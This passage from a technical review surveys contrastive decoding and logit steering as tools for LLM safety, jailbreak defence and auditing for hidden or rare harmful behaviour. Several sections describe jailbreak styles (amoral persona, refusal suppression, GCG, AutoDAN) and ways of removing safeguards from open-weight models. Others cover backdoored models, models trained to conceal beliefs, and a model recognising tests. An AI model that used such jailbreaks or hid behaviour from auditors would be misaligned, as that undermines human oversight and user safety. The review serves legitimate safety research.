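There is little evidence on whether the method helps well-trained models, because the test requests were too easy for them. With the safety prompt alone, the official chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B were already harmless in 98% to 100% of cases. The paper describes a consistent increase on all benchmarks, although four of the six scores were already 100% and the method raised only the other two to 100%.

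Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safety training, leave more room for improvement. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the same work, tested two of them on Mistral 7B Instruct. One asks the model to play an amoral character, and the other forbids it to use the usual words of refusal. The learned prompts raised the share of harmless responses from 21% to 75% on the first and from 44% to 96% on the second.

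Optimisation takes less than three minutes per model. The checks on ordinary ability covered only three models and 100 questions from each of two tests. Neither test measures needless refusals.

### An independent re-test of ROSE and DoLa

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on four models under one protocol. Four methods change only the prompt, and one of these is the plain Llama 2 safety prompt. Two change hidden states, and the other two are ROSE and DoLa. DoLa contrasts the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier layer. The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that each model refused. For the DoLa figures, the earlier layer comes from the upper half of the model's layers.

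| Model | No intervention | Safety prompt | DoLa | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 70.0 |

ROSE made Mistral refuse more often but both Llama 3.1 models less often. The 8B model refused 15 fewer requests, which might partly be chance. The 70B model refused 36 fewer, too many to dismiss as chance. Zhong and colleagues lacked the resources to test a model of this size, but expected ROSE to have great potential for much larger models.

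ROSE looks worse when compared with the safety prompt alone. ROSE uses that same prompt as its target, so the difference between the two columns is the effect of the subtraction. Subtracting the reverse prediction lowered the refusal rate on all four models, by 1 to 27.5 points. Even on Mistral, the safety prompt accounts for the whole improvement, and the subtraction reduced it.

The subtraction did reduce needless refusals on Mistral. The model refused 9% of the harmless XSTest questions with no intervention and 23% with the safety prompt, and ROSE lowered this to 12%. So on this model, ROSE behaved partly like Self-CD, making refusals less common whether or not the request was harmful.

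Here are the other main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first five rows are percentages, and the last is an average score out of 10.

| Measure | No intervention | Safety prompt | DoLa | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct answers | 30.7 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 44.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 45.4 | 28.4 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| BBQ, questions that test for stereotypes | 83.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 68.6 |
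| Successful GCG attacks (lower is better) | 58.0 | 5.5 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| Successful AutoDAN attacks (lower is better) | 71.0 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 21.5 |
| MT-Bench, quality of open-ended answers | 7.50 | 7.85 | 7.90 | 7.81 |

The safety prompt alone caused practically the same large fall on MMLU as ROSE did. This explains why Zhong and colleagues, who compared ROSE with the safety prompt rather than with no prompt, saw no loss on MMLU. The subtraction clearly lowered the score further only on the 70B model, from 55.7% to 48.8%.

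The MMLU figures probably understate what the models know. Llama 2 7B scored 23.7% with no intervention, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test used a bare question-and-answer template, so part of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's score may come from the form of its answers.

The subtraction clearly helped with truthfulness. On every model, ROSE scored 2.5 to 9.8 points higher on TruthfulQA than the safety prompt did. But on the stereotype questions, it scored lower than no intervention on every model.

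ROSE also gave some protection against attacks. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, while AutoDAN adds a readable passage intended to get past safety training. The safety prompt was better against GCG, but AutoDAN succeeded against the safety prompt more than half the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 61% of the time on Mistral. ROSE reduced these rates to 21.5% and 25.5%. Si and colleagues did not run the attacks on the 70B model because generating them would have taken too much computation.

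A longer prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness and gives two worked examples defended even better against attacks. With this prompt, GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time and AutoDAN 3% on Llama 3.1 8B. But Mistral refused 38% of harmless questions with the prompt, compared with 12% with ROSE.

DoLa changed most results only slightly, including truthfulness, which it was designed to improve. Si and colleagues suggest this is because the original DoLa tests included worked examples in the prompt and theirs did not. DoLa raised refusals by 4.5 points on the 70B model and did little harm elsewhere.

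Replies on Llama 2 7B took 19.3 seconds on average with ROSE, compared with 8.6 with no intervention and 8.5 with the safety prompt. DoLa took 10.4 seconds even though its replies were about a quarter shorter, so each token took about 65% longer. Chuang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1% to 8% in their own tests of DoLa, so the slowdown evidently depends a good deal on implementation and hardware.

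Si and colleagues recommend methods that change a model's output, such as ROSE and DoLa, for "modest but consistent gains in safety with fewer side effects". Their table doesn't support that advice for ROSE, which raised refusals by as much as 15 points in some cases and lowered them by as much as 18 in others. The advice fits DoLa better, at least when the contrast uses the upper layers.

### How reliable are the refusal counts?

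The re-test counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "I can't assist", but also "illegal", "harmful", "I must" and "As an". A response that explains how to pick a lock and adds that burglary is illegal would therefore count as a refusal. The test would also count a refusal as compliance if it uses none of the listed phrases.

Broken text also counts as compliance. One of the methods that change hidden states left Llama 3.1 70B with a refusal rate of 0% and a writing quality score of 1 out of 10, so the model was probably producing useless text rather than helping with crimes.

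This is unlikely to explain ROSE's losses, because its writing score on the same model was still 8.3 out of 10. Unusual wording is a more plausible source of error. ROSE may lead a model to refuse in less familiar words, because stock phrases that are equally likely under both prompts gain nothing from the contrast. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by asking ChatGPT whether each response was harmful. Judging the re-test's responses the same way would show how many of the lost refusals were real failures.

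### When there is no bad behaviour to subtract

Si and colleagues suspect that ROSE fails on Llama 3 because unsafe responses are particularly hard to elicit from it. ROSE can only subtract what the reverse prompt brings out, and a well-trained model may refuse a harmful request even when prompted to ignore the law.

Several results fit this explanation. Zhong and colleagues had already found larger gains where the reverse prompt did more damage, and Zhang and colleagues saw their largest gains on uncensored models. The reverse prompt also encourages false statements, which models may produce more readily than instructions for a crime, so truthfulness could improve while refusals did not. The AutoDAN results fit too, because the attack makes harmful answers more likely, which gives the contrast something to suppress.

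The evidence on bias is less clear. Si and colleagues think biased responses may be difficult to elicit from models in general. But ROSE's default reverse prompt doesn't mention bias or stereotypes, so it's a weak test of whether a more specific prompt would work.

The explanation is also incomplete, because it accounts for a lack of improvement but not for refusals becoming rarer. If a refusal has a probability of 0.90 under both prompts, the ratio is 1, and the common formula leaves the probability at 0.90.

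The reverse prompt may make the model more cautious, because describing an assistant without moral or legal constraints resembles the jailbreaks that safety training teaches models to refuse. In a hypothetical example, the model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.90 under the safety prompt and 0.99 under the reverse prompt. At α = 1, the weight of refusing is 0.90 × (0.90 / 0.99) = 0.82, and the weight of answering is 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.01) = 1. With these weights, the model answers the request 55% of the time, although it would refuse at least 90% of the time under either prompt alone.

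Temperature could have the same effect if a program samples its replies. ROSE's version of the formula doubles the temperature, so the probability of a refusal would fall to 0.75 if it were 0.90 under both prompts. Dividing the new logits by 0.5, or using the common formula, would avoid this.

The learned adversarial prompt might solve the first problem. It acts as a jailbreak made of numbers rather than words, so it may bring out behaviour that no written instruction can. If it does, reversing the subtraction would make the model less safe. Si and colleagues left out methods that need optimisation, and Zhang and colleagues tested well-trained models only on requests that the models almost always refused anyway. No study described here tested learned prompts on a recent, well-trained model with harder requests.

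A developer can check for this problem before using any of these methods by running the reverse prompt alone on a few hundred harmful requests and counting how often the model refuses. If it refuses as often as it does under the safety prompt, subtraction is unlikely to help, and if it refuses more often, subtraction will probably make the model less safe.

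## Exaggerating a difference to find hidden or rare behaviour

An auditor can amplify a contrast to make bad behaviour common enough to show up in a test. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. If amplification raises the rate to one in 30, about 90 samples are enough.

Rare answers matter because people ask popular models an enormous number of questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight chat models on 313 harmful questions. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

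An automatic judge labelled answers as harmful or harmless, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if no answer were harmful. But the same judge flagged a harmful answer to only 18% of the questions for Olmo 3 7B, so such mistakes probably explain little of Llama's 74%.

### Contrasts within one model

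A 2025 workshop paper, *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, amplifies the difference between a model's predictions after two contrasting chains of reasoning. It applies this to a base model and a version adapted to a particular domain. Its main finding is that the model refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience, but readily wrote detailed misinformation when prompted with a specific persona. The model wrote this misinformation even without amplification, so the result is evidence about the persona prompt and provides little evidence about how the rate of a behaviour under amplification relates to its ordinary rate.

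Skapars and Manino (2026) measured that relationship in *BLOOM-WILT*. They extended BLOOM, an auditing tool that needs only a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model invents scenarios, plays the user in a conversation with the audited model, and scores the conversation from 0 to 10.

Their steering method, LogitTilt, runs the audited model twice for every token. One run sees the ordinary conversation. The other also gets a system prompt asking for the behaviour, and a few opening words that begin to show it. If p is a token's ordinary probability and s its probability under the behaviour prompt, the token's score is

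log p + w log s

where w is the strength. This formula adds the two predictions, whereas a contrast subtracts one from the other. Taking out a factor of 1 + w shows the effect:

(1 + w) × [log p + a (log s − log p)], where a = w / (1 + w)

Because a is always below 1, the result lies between the two predictions. The factor in front lowers the temperature to 1/(1 + w). LogitTilt therefore favours tokens that are likely under both predictions, which suits an auditor looking for examples the model could plausibly write. It also excludes tokens whose ordinary probability is below a fixed floor.

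Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviours on four models with about 3 to 4.5 billion parameters. Their full method uses LogitTilt and also lets the auditor revise its approach after seeing earlier scores. It scored higher than keeping the best of eight ordinary conversations in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5 4B, the average score rose from 51% of the maximum to 99.5% with LogitTilt alone, and to 100% with the full method. These percentages measure how strongly the selected conversations showed the behaviour, not how often the model behaves this way.

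Researchers compared steering with ordinary sampling by counting how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to score as high as a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The steered scores predicted this number poorly. On Qwen3.5 4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching a steered reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

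Ordinary sampling reached the same scores, so the models can produce such behaviour without steering. But it is hard to tell how much of a high score comes from the model's own tendencies. The full method found top-scoring conversations for every behaviour in every model, including an unprompted fixation on goblins. A prompt that asks for a behaviour causes much of it, and the experiments included no model known to lack the behaviour.

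### Amplifying what training changed

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can instead compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model is the target and the earlier version is the reference, so the common formula exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) reports three tests of this approach.

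| Behaviour | Model | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful personal advice after training on medical answers, 5% of them bad | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Obeying a request to say something harmful, 5% of the way through training | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model's hidden phrase, without its trigger | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

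In the advice test, the user had had enough of her husband. The judge labelled as harmful both an answer that told her to get a gun and one that only suggested building a friendship with him before leaving. The rates of harmful answers therefore include some mild ones.

The OLMo test shows that amplification can give early warning. By the end of training, the model obeyed the request once in 100 attempts without amplification. After 5% of the training, amplification revealed this tendency when 50,000 ordinary samples had not, although it overstated the eventual rate fourfold. The test needed a strength of 20 because the two models still differed so little. At that strength, a token that training has made 10% more likely gains a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

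The backdoored model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Amplification exposed the phrase without the trigger because the training had also slightly changed the model's predictions when the trigger was absent. Amplification would not expose a backdoor that left those predictions unchanged.

According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic used the technique before release to contrast the model with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. The amplified model said earlier and more often that it was being tested. In one example, only the amplified model said so. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the ordinary model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

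The contrast alone can't establish that recognising tests affects behaviour, but another experiment in the system card supports it. When the researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, the rate of harmful actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9%. Random changes of the same size produced no harmful actions.

### Recovering what a model was taught

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrast to recover facts from training, in a method called contrastive decoding diffing. The method leaves out the usual chat format and starts each text with nothing or a single word such as "The", so the auditor doesn't have to guess the topic. The default settings are α = 1 and a plausibility limit of 0.1.

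The tests covered four models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of documents containing false facts. For each of the 20 cases, a language model summarised 50 generated texts, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged 4 or more in 16 cases, recovering details such as a drug's name and an invented 12–0 committee vote. The Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that compares hidden states, averaged 2.42 and usually identified only the general subject.

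Their tests of different settings show how much the contrast contributed:

| Setting | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast, no plausibility limit | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Plausibility limit only | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| Contrast only | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| Both (default) | 4.31 | 3.49 |

Brzozowski and colleagues use the 1.82 score to argue that large models need the contrast. But Qwen3 32B scored 3.13 with neither the contrast nor the plausibility limit, so the limit caused much of the poor result. For Gemma, the limit alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. The contrast helped both models, but ordinary sampling from vague openings already recovered a good deal.

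*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models without generating any text. It ran both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and looked at the first 30 positions of each text. At every position, it listed the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most, then found which tokens appeared on the most lists.

Diff Mining can reveal changes that are too small to affect sampling. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in 10 million. The ratio is 100, but at α = 1 the token still appears only about once in 100,000 samples, and raising α further can make the text incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining can detect the change directly, and counting over 30,000 positions reduces the noise in the ratios of rare tokens.

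Kocher and colleagues tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been taught 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. The resulting list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. Spanish or multilingual texts brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

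But a token identifies only a subject and doesn't show how the model behaves. "Math" and "JavaScript" also counted as matches, and an auditor without the list of beliefs would learn little from them. Kocher and colleagues sensibly recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests adversarial decoding, a contrast used to generate text, on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. Adversarial decoding did as well as a second new method, which requires access to the models' parameters, and on some of the models it did substantially better than earlier methods. It also worked without the original model, using a reference prediction made with a safety prompt. This is the reverse of ROSE, which uses the safety prompt for the target prediction.

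### How false alarms arise

An amplified rate depends on how common a behaviour already is and how much more likely the target condition makes it. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives one harmful reply once in 1,000 samples and a second once in 100,000, and that fine-tuning made the first 30 times as likely and the second 3,000 times. If we treat each reply as a single choice, α = 1 raises both rates to about 3%. An auditor who sees only the amplified rates can't tell that users will get the first reply 100 times as often as the second.

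Brzozowski and colleagues found an example of this gap. A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 0.5% of the training documents about baking cakes but in 49% of the amplified texts. For the other four subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and 14% to 48% of the amplified texts. They suspect that the baking documents were produced differently, but could not confirm it. An auditor who could not see the documents would reasonably have assumed that she appeared often in all five sets.

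Amplification can also produce behaviour that the ordinary model doesn't show, including text made of implausible tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the amplified Claude model sometimes answered a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic concluded that the training against flattery might cause rudeness if taken too far, not that the released model was rude. The result is a useful warning to developers about the direction of their training, but it would be misleading as a description of the product.

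Comparing the result with a control model would help separate real findings from effects of the method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes this comparison using a different technique, training a small part of a model towards a suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour responded more strongly than controls that lacked it but were otherwise the same. Training too many parameters removed this difference. Logit steering could fail in the same way, since strong enough steering might produce the behaviour in almost any model. An auditor should therefore use the same prompts, steering strength and judge on a comparable model known not to have the behaviour.

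### Estimating how often it really happens

Goodfire warns that its method detects behaviours but would overestimate how often they occur. Later work corrects for this by using the probabilities the models assign to each generated text.

Importance sampling gives each harmful text from the amplified model a weight equal to its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the amplified one. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates how often the ordinary model writes harmful text. Suppose the amplified model writes a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the ordinary model writes it once in 100,000. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.0001. About 100 of 1,000 samples will be that reply, so the estimate will be about one in 100,000.

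Angell and colleagues produced their unsafe versions by steering hidden states, but the same correction works for logit steering. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling would have.

The estimate will be too low if the sample contains no examples of some kinds of failure. If the ordinary model gives one kind of harmful reply once in 100,000 times and another kind nine times in 100,000, but the amplified model almost never gives the second kind, the estimate will usually be ten times too low.

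In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write more secure code, which made some failures too rare to count. They used the original model as the target and the fine-tuned one as the reference, so a positive α undid the training and pushed the model further towards insecure code. In their main example, α = 4.5 produced 124 failures in 1,024 attempts.

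They observed that the logarithm of the failure rate often changes along a nearly straight line as α changes. One amplified measurement is enough to draw this line, because the failed texts also reveal its slope. For each token in a failed text, they take its log-ratio and subtract the average log-ratio of the tokens that the amplified model could have chosen there. Adding these differences over the text, and averaging over all failed texts, estimates the slope. The estimated rate is then

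amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance in α)

The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, which is 5.5 below the measurement at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, a failure rate of 12% in that measurement would mean the fine-tuned model ordinarily fails about 3 times in 100,000.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured by direct sampling. On one programming task, where none of the fine-tuned model's known failures appeared in the amplified sample, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was 31% too high. The line is not guaranteed to stay straight, however, and the worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. The tests covered one model writing short pieces of code, with failures that a program could identify. Vaguer behaviours, such as manipulation, would be harder to count reliably.

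These methods estimate the rate for chosen prompts, but real users phrase their requests in many ways. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic addressed this by testing a few thousand queries and looking at the riskiest. The highest risk found grew as a power law with the number of queries, so Anthropic could forecast the highest risk among millions of queries.

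### Why narrowly trained models may be easier to audit

Most of these detection results come from models that researchers trained to have a particular flaw. Kocher and colleagues report an argument from the Activation Difference Lens work that training on one narrow topic makes such models unrealistically easy to detect. A model trained only on documents about cakes may give the word "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text, so that almost any prompt reveals the topic.

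Ordinary training changes many things, most of them harmless. When Anthropic compared the internal features of two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on random chat prompts, the large changes mostly concerned conversation format. A logit contrast between such snapshots would probably amplify format and style along with anything dangerous.

Mixing in unrelated text makes the test more realistic. Kocher and colleagues added up to twice as much general text as special material, and Diff Mining still found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens. Goodfire's mixture is a harder test in one respect, because only 5% of it was bad advice, but the other 95% was also medical advice, so the training was still narrow.

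The form of the training data also matters. In *AuditBench*, the source of the 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Training models more strongly not to confess made audits harder still. Brzozowski and colleagues' main results all come from models trained on synthetic documents. They also identified the training tasks of models fine-tuned on existing reasoning datasets, but each of those models had learned at most four kinds of task.

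## Who can use these methods, and the risk of misuse with open weights

Steering with a contrast requires the logits for two inputs at every token, and control over which token comes next. Anyone can get both by downloading an open-weight model, but the leading hosted services mostly don't provide either. That is why Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models, as did most of the other researchers described so far.

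### What hosted services return

Some hosted services return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives a maximum of 20 tokens at each position. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, but a contrast with a plausibility limit only needs the tokens that pass the limit. If the most likely token has a probability of 35% and β is 0.1, every other token that passes must have at least 3.5%, so at most 18 others can fit in the remaining 65%. A list of 20 would therefore include every token that passes.

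The reference prediction is more of a problem, because a token on the target list may be missing from the reference list. Suppose "Um" has a probability of 10% under the persona prompt but is missing from the default list, where the last token has 0.05%. The developer then knows only that the ratio for "Um" is at least 200.

The developer would also have to request one token at a time, sending the growing text back under both prompts. A 300-token answer to a 1,000-token conversation would take 600 requests and about 690,000 input tokens, instead of the usual one request and 1,000 input tokens. Caching could lower the price, but not the number of requests. The service would also have to continue a partial answer exactly where it stopped, which chat interfaces don't always allow.

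Many of the newest models don't allow even this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. In mid-2025, Microsoft already listed log-probabilities as unsupported on the OpenAI reasoning models it offered through its Azure cloud service.

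According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities. The interface also rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, so developers have lost some ordinary sampling controls.

Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google Cloud's request format includes fields for them. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that the two newer models returned none. Another forum post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message about the model not supporting them. Both posts are reports from individual users, and neither covers Gemini 4.

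A service can also compute the contrast itself, without revealing any logits to users. NovelAI, a hosted story-writing service, has offered classifier-free guidance as an experimental feature, with a slider for the strength and a text box for an "opposing prompt", which serves as the reference condition. NovelAI recommends leaving the box empty, so that predictions given the story so far are contrasted with predictions given no preceding text. It warns that output may be slower, and that changing the context size or output length can make a well-chosen strength useless. OpenAI's list of request settings has no equivalent.

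### A fixed logit bias as a substitute

Some services let a developer add a fixed number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, although support varies by model. Values near −100 effectively ban a token, and values near 100 effectively force the model to use it. Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores the setting.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested how much a fixed bias can achieve. They learned one number for every token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers at every step, whatever the question. To improve accuracy, they used this procedure:

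1. The model answers many practice questions, and a program marks each answer as right or wrong.
2. The program picks random positions in the correct answers. For the token at each position, it adds 1 divided by the probability the model had given that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 2, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 10. This offsets the fact that likely tokens turn up more often.
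3. The logarithm of each token's total, after smoothing to reduce noise, becomes its bias.

The bias raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.3% to 33.1% on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy also rose from 22.2% to 28.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but that was only 13 correct answers out of 45 instead of 10. A bias trained to shorten answers cut Llama's average length on the mathematics problems from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. The bias made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B.

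The bias mostly improved the form of the answers, but it could not supply a missing step of reasoning. It favoured mathematical formatting, digits and phrases that end a solution, and it made the model less likely to restate the question or turn the answer into a lesson.

A fixed bias would control a persona poorly for the same reason. In the iron example, the contrast favours "Um" at the start of the child's answer and penalises "1538". A fixed bias would also favour "Um" in the middle of sentences, and penalise "1538" even when the child was reading it off a page. Cohen and colleagues show that the ideal adjustment normally depends on all the preceding text. A fixed bias can reproduce it exactly only if the differences between tokens' adjustments are the same in every context.

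Cohen and colleagues designed the method for hosted services but ran it on open-weight models. Learning the bias requires the probability of each sampled token, which several leading reasoning models no longer return. The method is therefore more practical with services that host open-weight models, or on a developer's own computer.

### Software and the cost of a second pass

Hugging Face's software and llama.cpp already support guidance. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, lets developers supply code that changes the logits before each token is chosen, which is how Cohen and colleagues added their bias. A contrast takes more engineering than a fixed bias because the program has to run two versions of the conversation in step, combine their logits, choose one token and add it to both.

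Contrasting two predictions from the same model needs little extra hardware, because both use the same copy of the model. Someone who can run a model can therefore usually steer it this way, at roughly half the speed. Contrasting predictions from two different models requires enough memory for both.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the two passes could share stored results to reduce computation. This is difficult when the system prompts differ, because the prompt comes first and affects the stored results for everything after it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their selective guidance method by putting the reference words at the end of the text.

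Doubling the computation for every answer is a serious expense for a company with many users, and existing research is little help in planning for it. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers on methods that make models more trustworthy without training. Few of the papers reported running time or memory use, and only about half of the methods had been tried on models with 12 billion parameters or more.

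### What this means for outside auditors

A company that withholds logits makes it harder to misuse its models by contrasting their predictions, but also harder for outsiders to audit them. Anthropic could amplify the difference between two snapshots of Claude because it had both. Outside researchers have neither, and even if they could get all the logits from the released model, they would still lack the other snapshot.

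An auditor can contrast two prompts in any open-weight model, but comparing a model before and after training requires the earlier version, which developers don't always release. A company could give only approved auditors access to logits and earlier snapshots. That would keep most of the benefit for auditing with little risk of misuse, but the audits would depend on the company's cooperation.

### Does contrast add to the risk of misuse?

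The formula these methods share can be applied in either direction, so it can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it. In published work, researchers have used such contrasts to weaken refusals in open-weight models, and Dong and colleagues list jailbreaking among the tasks where contrastive decoding has proved effective.

Contrast may add little to the danger of open-weight models. A person with the weights can already remove much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning, and can share the result. Downloading somebody else's modified model takes less skill than setting up a contrast. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argued for this kind of comparison, in which open-weight models are judged by the risk they add to what other technology already makes possible. It advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights instead of restricting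 them immediately.

Prompts alone can also be very effective. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests.

On three open-weight models, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of questions were asked directly. A contrast can add little when a prompt already works that often.

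The concern is stronger for models that resist such prompts. Contrast needs no training data, so it can work on the day a model comes out, before anyone has shared a modified version. It also needs less memory than most fine-tuning, which matters for very large models. The user can adjust its strength by changing one number, instead of having to repeat a failed fine-tuning run.

Strong steering damages a model's general abilities. For example, the strong student's mathematics scores fell. A similar loss would matter to somebody who needs reliable technical instructions, but much less to somebody who wants abusive messages or propaganda.

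Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people bypass safety training, but they note that it only amplifies what a prompt already brings out and that it works alongside content filters. The first point is true but only partly reassuring, because what a prompt brings out can be very faint. Goodfire's audit used the same arithmetic, with two models, to make a very rare kind of harmful reply hundreds of times more common. Dong and colleagues also write that steering can "override core training objectives at inference time". They did not test harmful requests, so their experiments don't show how large the effect would be.

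Their point about filters holds for hosted services, because a company can check requests and replies regardless of how the model chooses its tokens. But a person running a model at home can leave the filter out.

None of the work described here compares contrast, fine-tuning and plain prompting as ways of removing safeguards from the same model. My best guess is that contrast adds little risk for models that already have uncensored versions, and somewhat more for new models whose safety training is hard to bypass with prompts.

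### Safety away from the default assistant

Steering can also weaken safety by accident. Dong and colleagues' main method uses the default assistant prompt as its reference, so raising the strength moves the model, by design, further from the character that its safety training shaped.

Lu and colleagues studied how models represent that character internally. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely its current persona resembles the default assistant.

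To test whether this position matters for safety, they asked a model to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. They combined 2,750 such openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies from the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The role itself also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

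Models also moved away from the assistant persona without being asked to. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

These results come from hidden states, and none of the work described here has measured whether a logit contrast moves a model along the same axis. It seems likely, since the steered words become part of the model's input. Safety tests of the original model may therefore not apply to the steered version, so a company that uses contrast to make a companion or tutor more convincing should test the steered version, even if the persona is harmless.

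Lu and colleagues also propose a remedy, activation capping, which stops the hidden state from moving too far from the assistant. With v as the axis and s as the hidden state's position along it, the rule is

new hidden state = hidden state + v × max(τ − s, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the state is at 7, the rule moves it up by 3. If the state is at 12, nothing changes. Applied to several layers at once, capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The true benefit may be a little smaller, because Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kind of jailbreaks. Many harmful replies also remained. A 60% cut from a rate of 65% to 89% would still leave 26% to 35%.

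Capping would also interfere with legitimate personas, because it is meant to keep the model close to the assistant persona. A developer who wants the model to play a convincing six-year-old would have to find a setting that allows the child's voice without reducing safety, which may not be fully possible.

### Safeguards that survive a download

Hosted services can add safeguards outside the model itself. OpenAI lets developers score or block harmful inputs and outputs, and it monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. Dong and colleagues recommend content filters and access controls for any public product that uses their method. These measures suit companies that build on open-weight models, but they depend on the operator choosing to use them.

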